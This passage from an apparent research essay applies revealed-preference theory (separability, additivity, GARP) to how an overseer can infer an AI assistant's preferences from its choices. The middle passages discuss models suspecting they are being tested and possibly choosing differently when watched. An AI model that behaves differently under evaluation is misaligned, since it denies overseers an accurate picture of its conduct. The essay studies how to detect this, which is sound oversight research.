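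Separability restricts only comparisons between options that reveal the same information. Picking an option from a menu reveals that it is better than the rest, so no two options on the same menu reveal the same information. The log in the 3SAT construction also lacked the comparisons that separability restricts, but the overseer could ask for them. Asking doesn't help here, because the answer itself reveals information. The theorem holds even if the observer designs the menus.

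Requiring additivity rules out some patterns of choice again. Suppose the value of picking x is u(x) minus a separate penalty for each rejected option, where each penalty depends on x and the option rejected. Cummings and colleagues give an example that no such formula fits. Offered two plans at a time, the assistant picks z over x, w over z, and x over w. When plan y is added to any of these pairs, the assistant switches to the plan it had rejected from that pair.

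The first switch, from z to x, means that revealing a preference for z over y costs more than revealing one for x over y. By the same reasoning, the other two switches mean that the cost is higher for w than for z, and higher for x than for w. These three conclusions form a cycle, so they can't all be true. In general, the test is a set of linear inequalities, one for each rejected option. (The paper calls this test far too large to write down, but that is a concern only if the data cover a vast number of menus.)

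Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. The theorem also requires a model to care what its choices reveal, which the suspicion alone doesn't show. But if the suspicion were frequent, it would be hard to tell from the tests whether the model cares, because there would be few cases without suspicion to compare against. If a model suspected a test in 19 of every 20 cases, for example, only 50 of 1,000 test cases would be without suspicion, and those 50 might be unusual in other ways.

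A better check would compare test jobs with closely matched jobs from ordinary work. If the assistant chooses differently in the two settings, its test results are a poor guide to its choices in ordinary work. If it chooses the same way, the overseer can at least use the tests to predict those choices, although the assistant may suspect it is being tested in both settings. Cummings and colleagues point out that an observer can learn a lot from a chooser who doesn't know anyone is watching. This is one advantage of an ordinary log over a questionnaire, though the log leaves out many comparisons.

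### Prediction from approximate consistency

One reply to all these problems is that a utility can be useful even if choices don't fit it exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, give evidence for this from human choices. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, a model that forecasts time series, on simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict the choices of 154 real people, each of whom had divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Only 20 of these people made choices that satisfied GARP.

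Given a person's first 35 choices, the fine-tuned model predicted the next one with 31 percent less error than the original model. Over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices, the error was 17 to 18 percent lower. Predictions of the next ten choices improved for 121 of the 154 people. So training on perfectly consistent choices can improve predictions about people who are mostly inconsistent.

However, Aguiar and Kashaev did not compare this with training on simulated consumers who respond to prices but violate GARP. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how budgets and prices work in general. Chronos-2 also forecasts only other people's choices, so the study doesn't test whether an AI system's own choices are consistent.

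An overseer could support the same reply for separability by fitting an additive reward to part of the assistant's log and using it to predict the choices in the rest. The remaining jobs should combine levels of helpfulness, cost and risk in ways the first part did not. The overseer would then predict the same choices with a formula that allows interactions. If the additive reward predicts at least as well, its separate parts are useful even if a few choices contradict it.

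Asking the assistant each question twice shows how accurately a formula could predict its answers. If the two answers match 90 percent of the time, and all the questions are equally noisy, no formula can predict more than about 95 percent of its answers.

The predictions should also hold in new wordings and roles, and on real jobs that give no sign of being tests. Predictions that succeed on one kind of behaviour may fail on another, as Zhou and Ackerman's results on effort showed.
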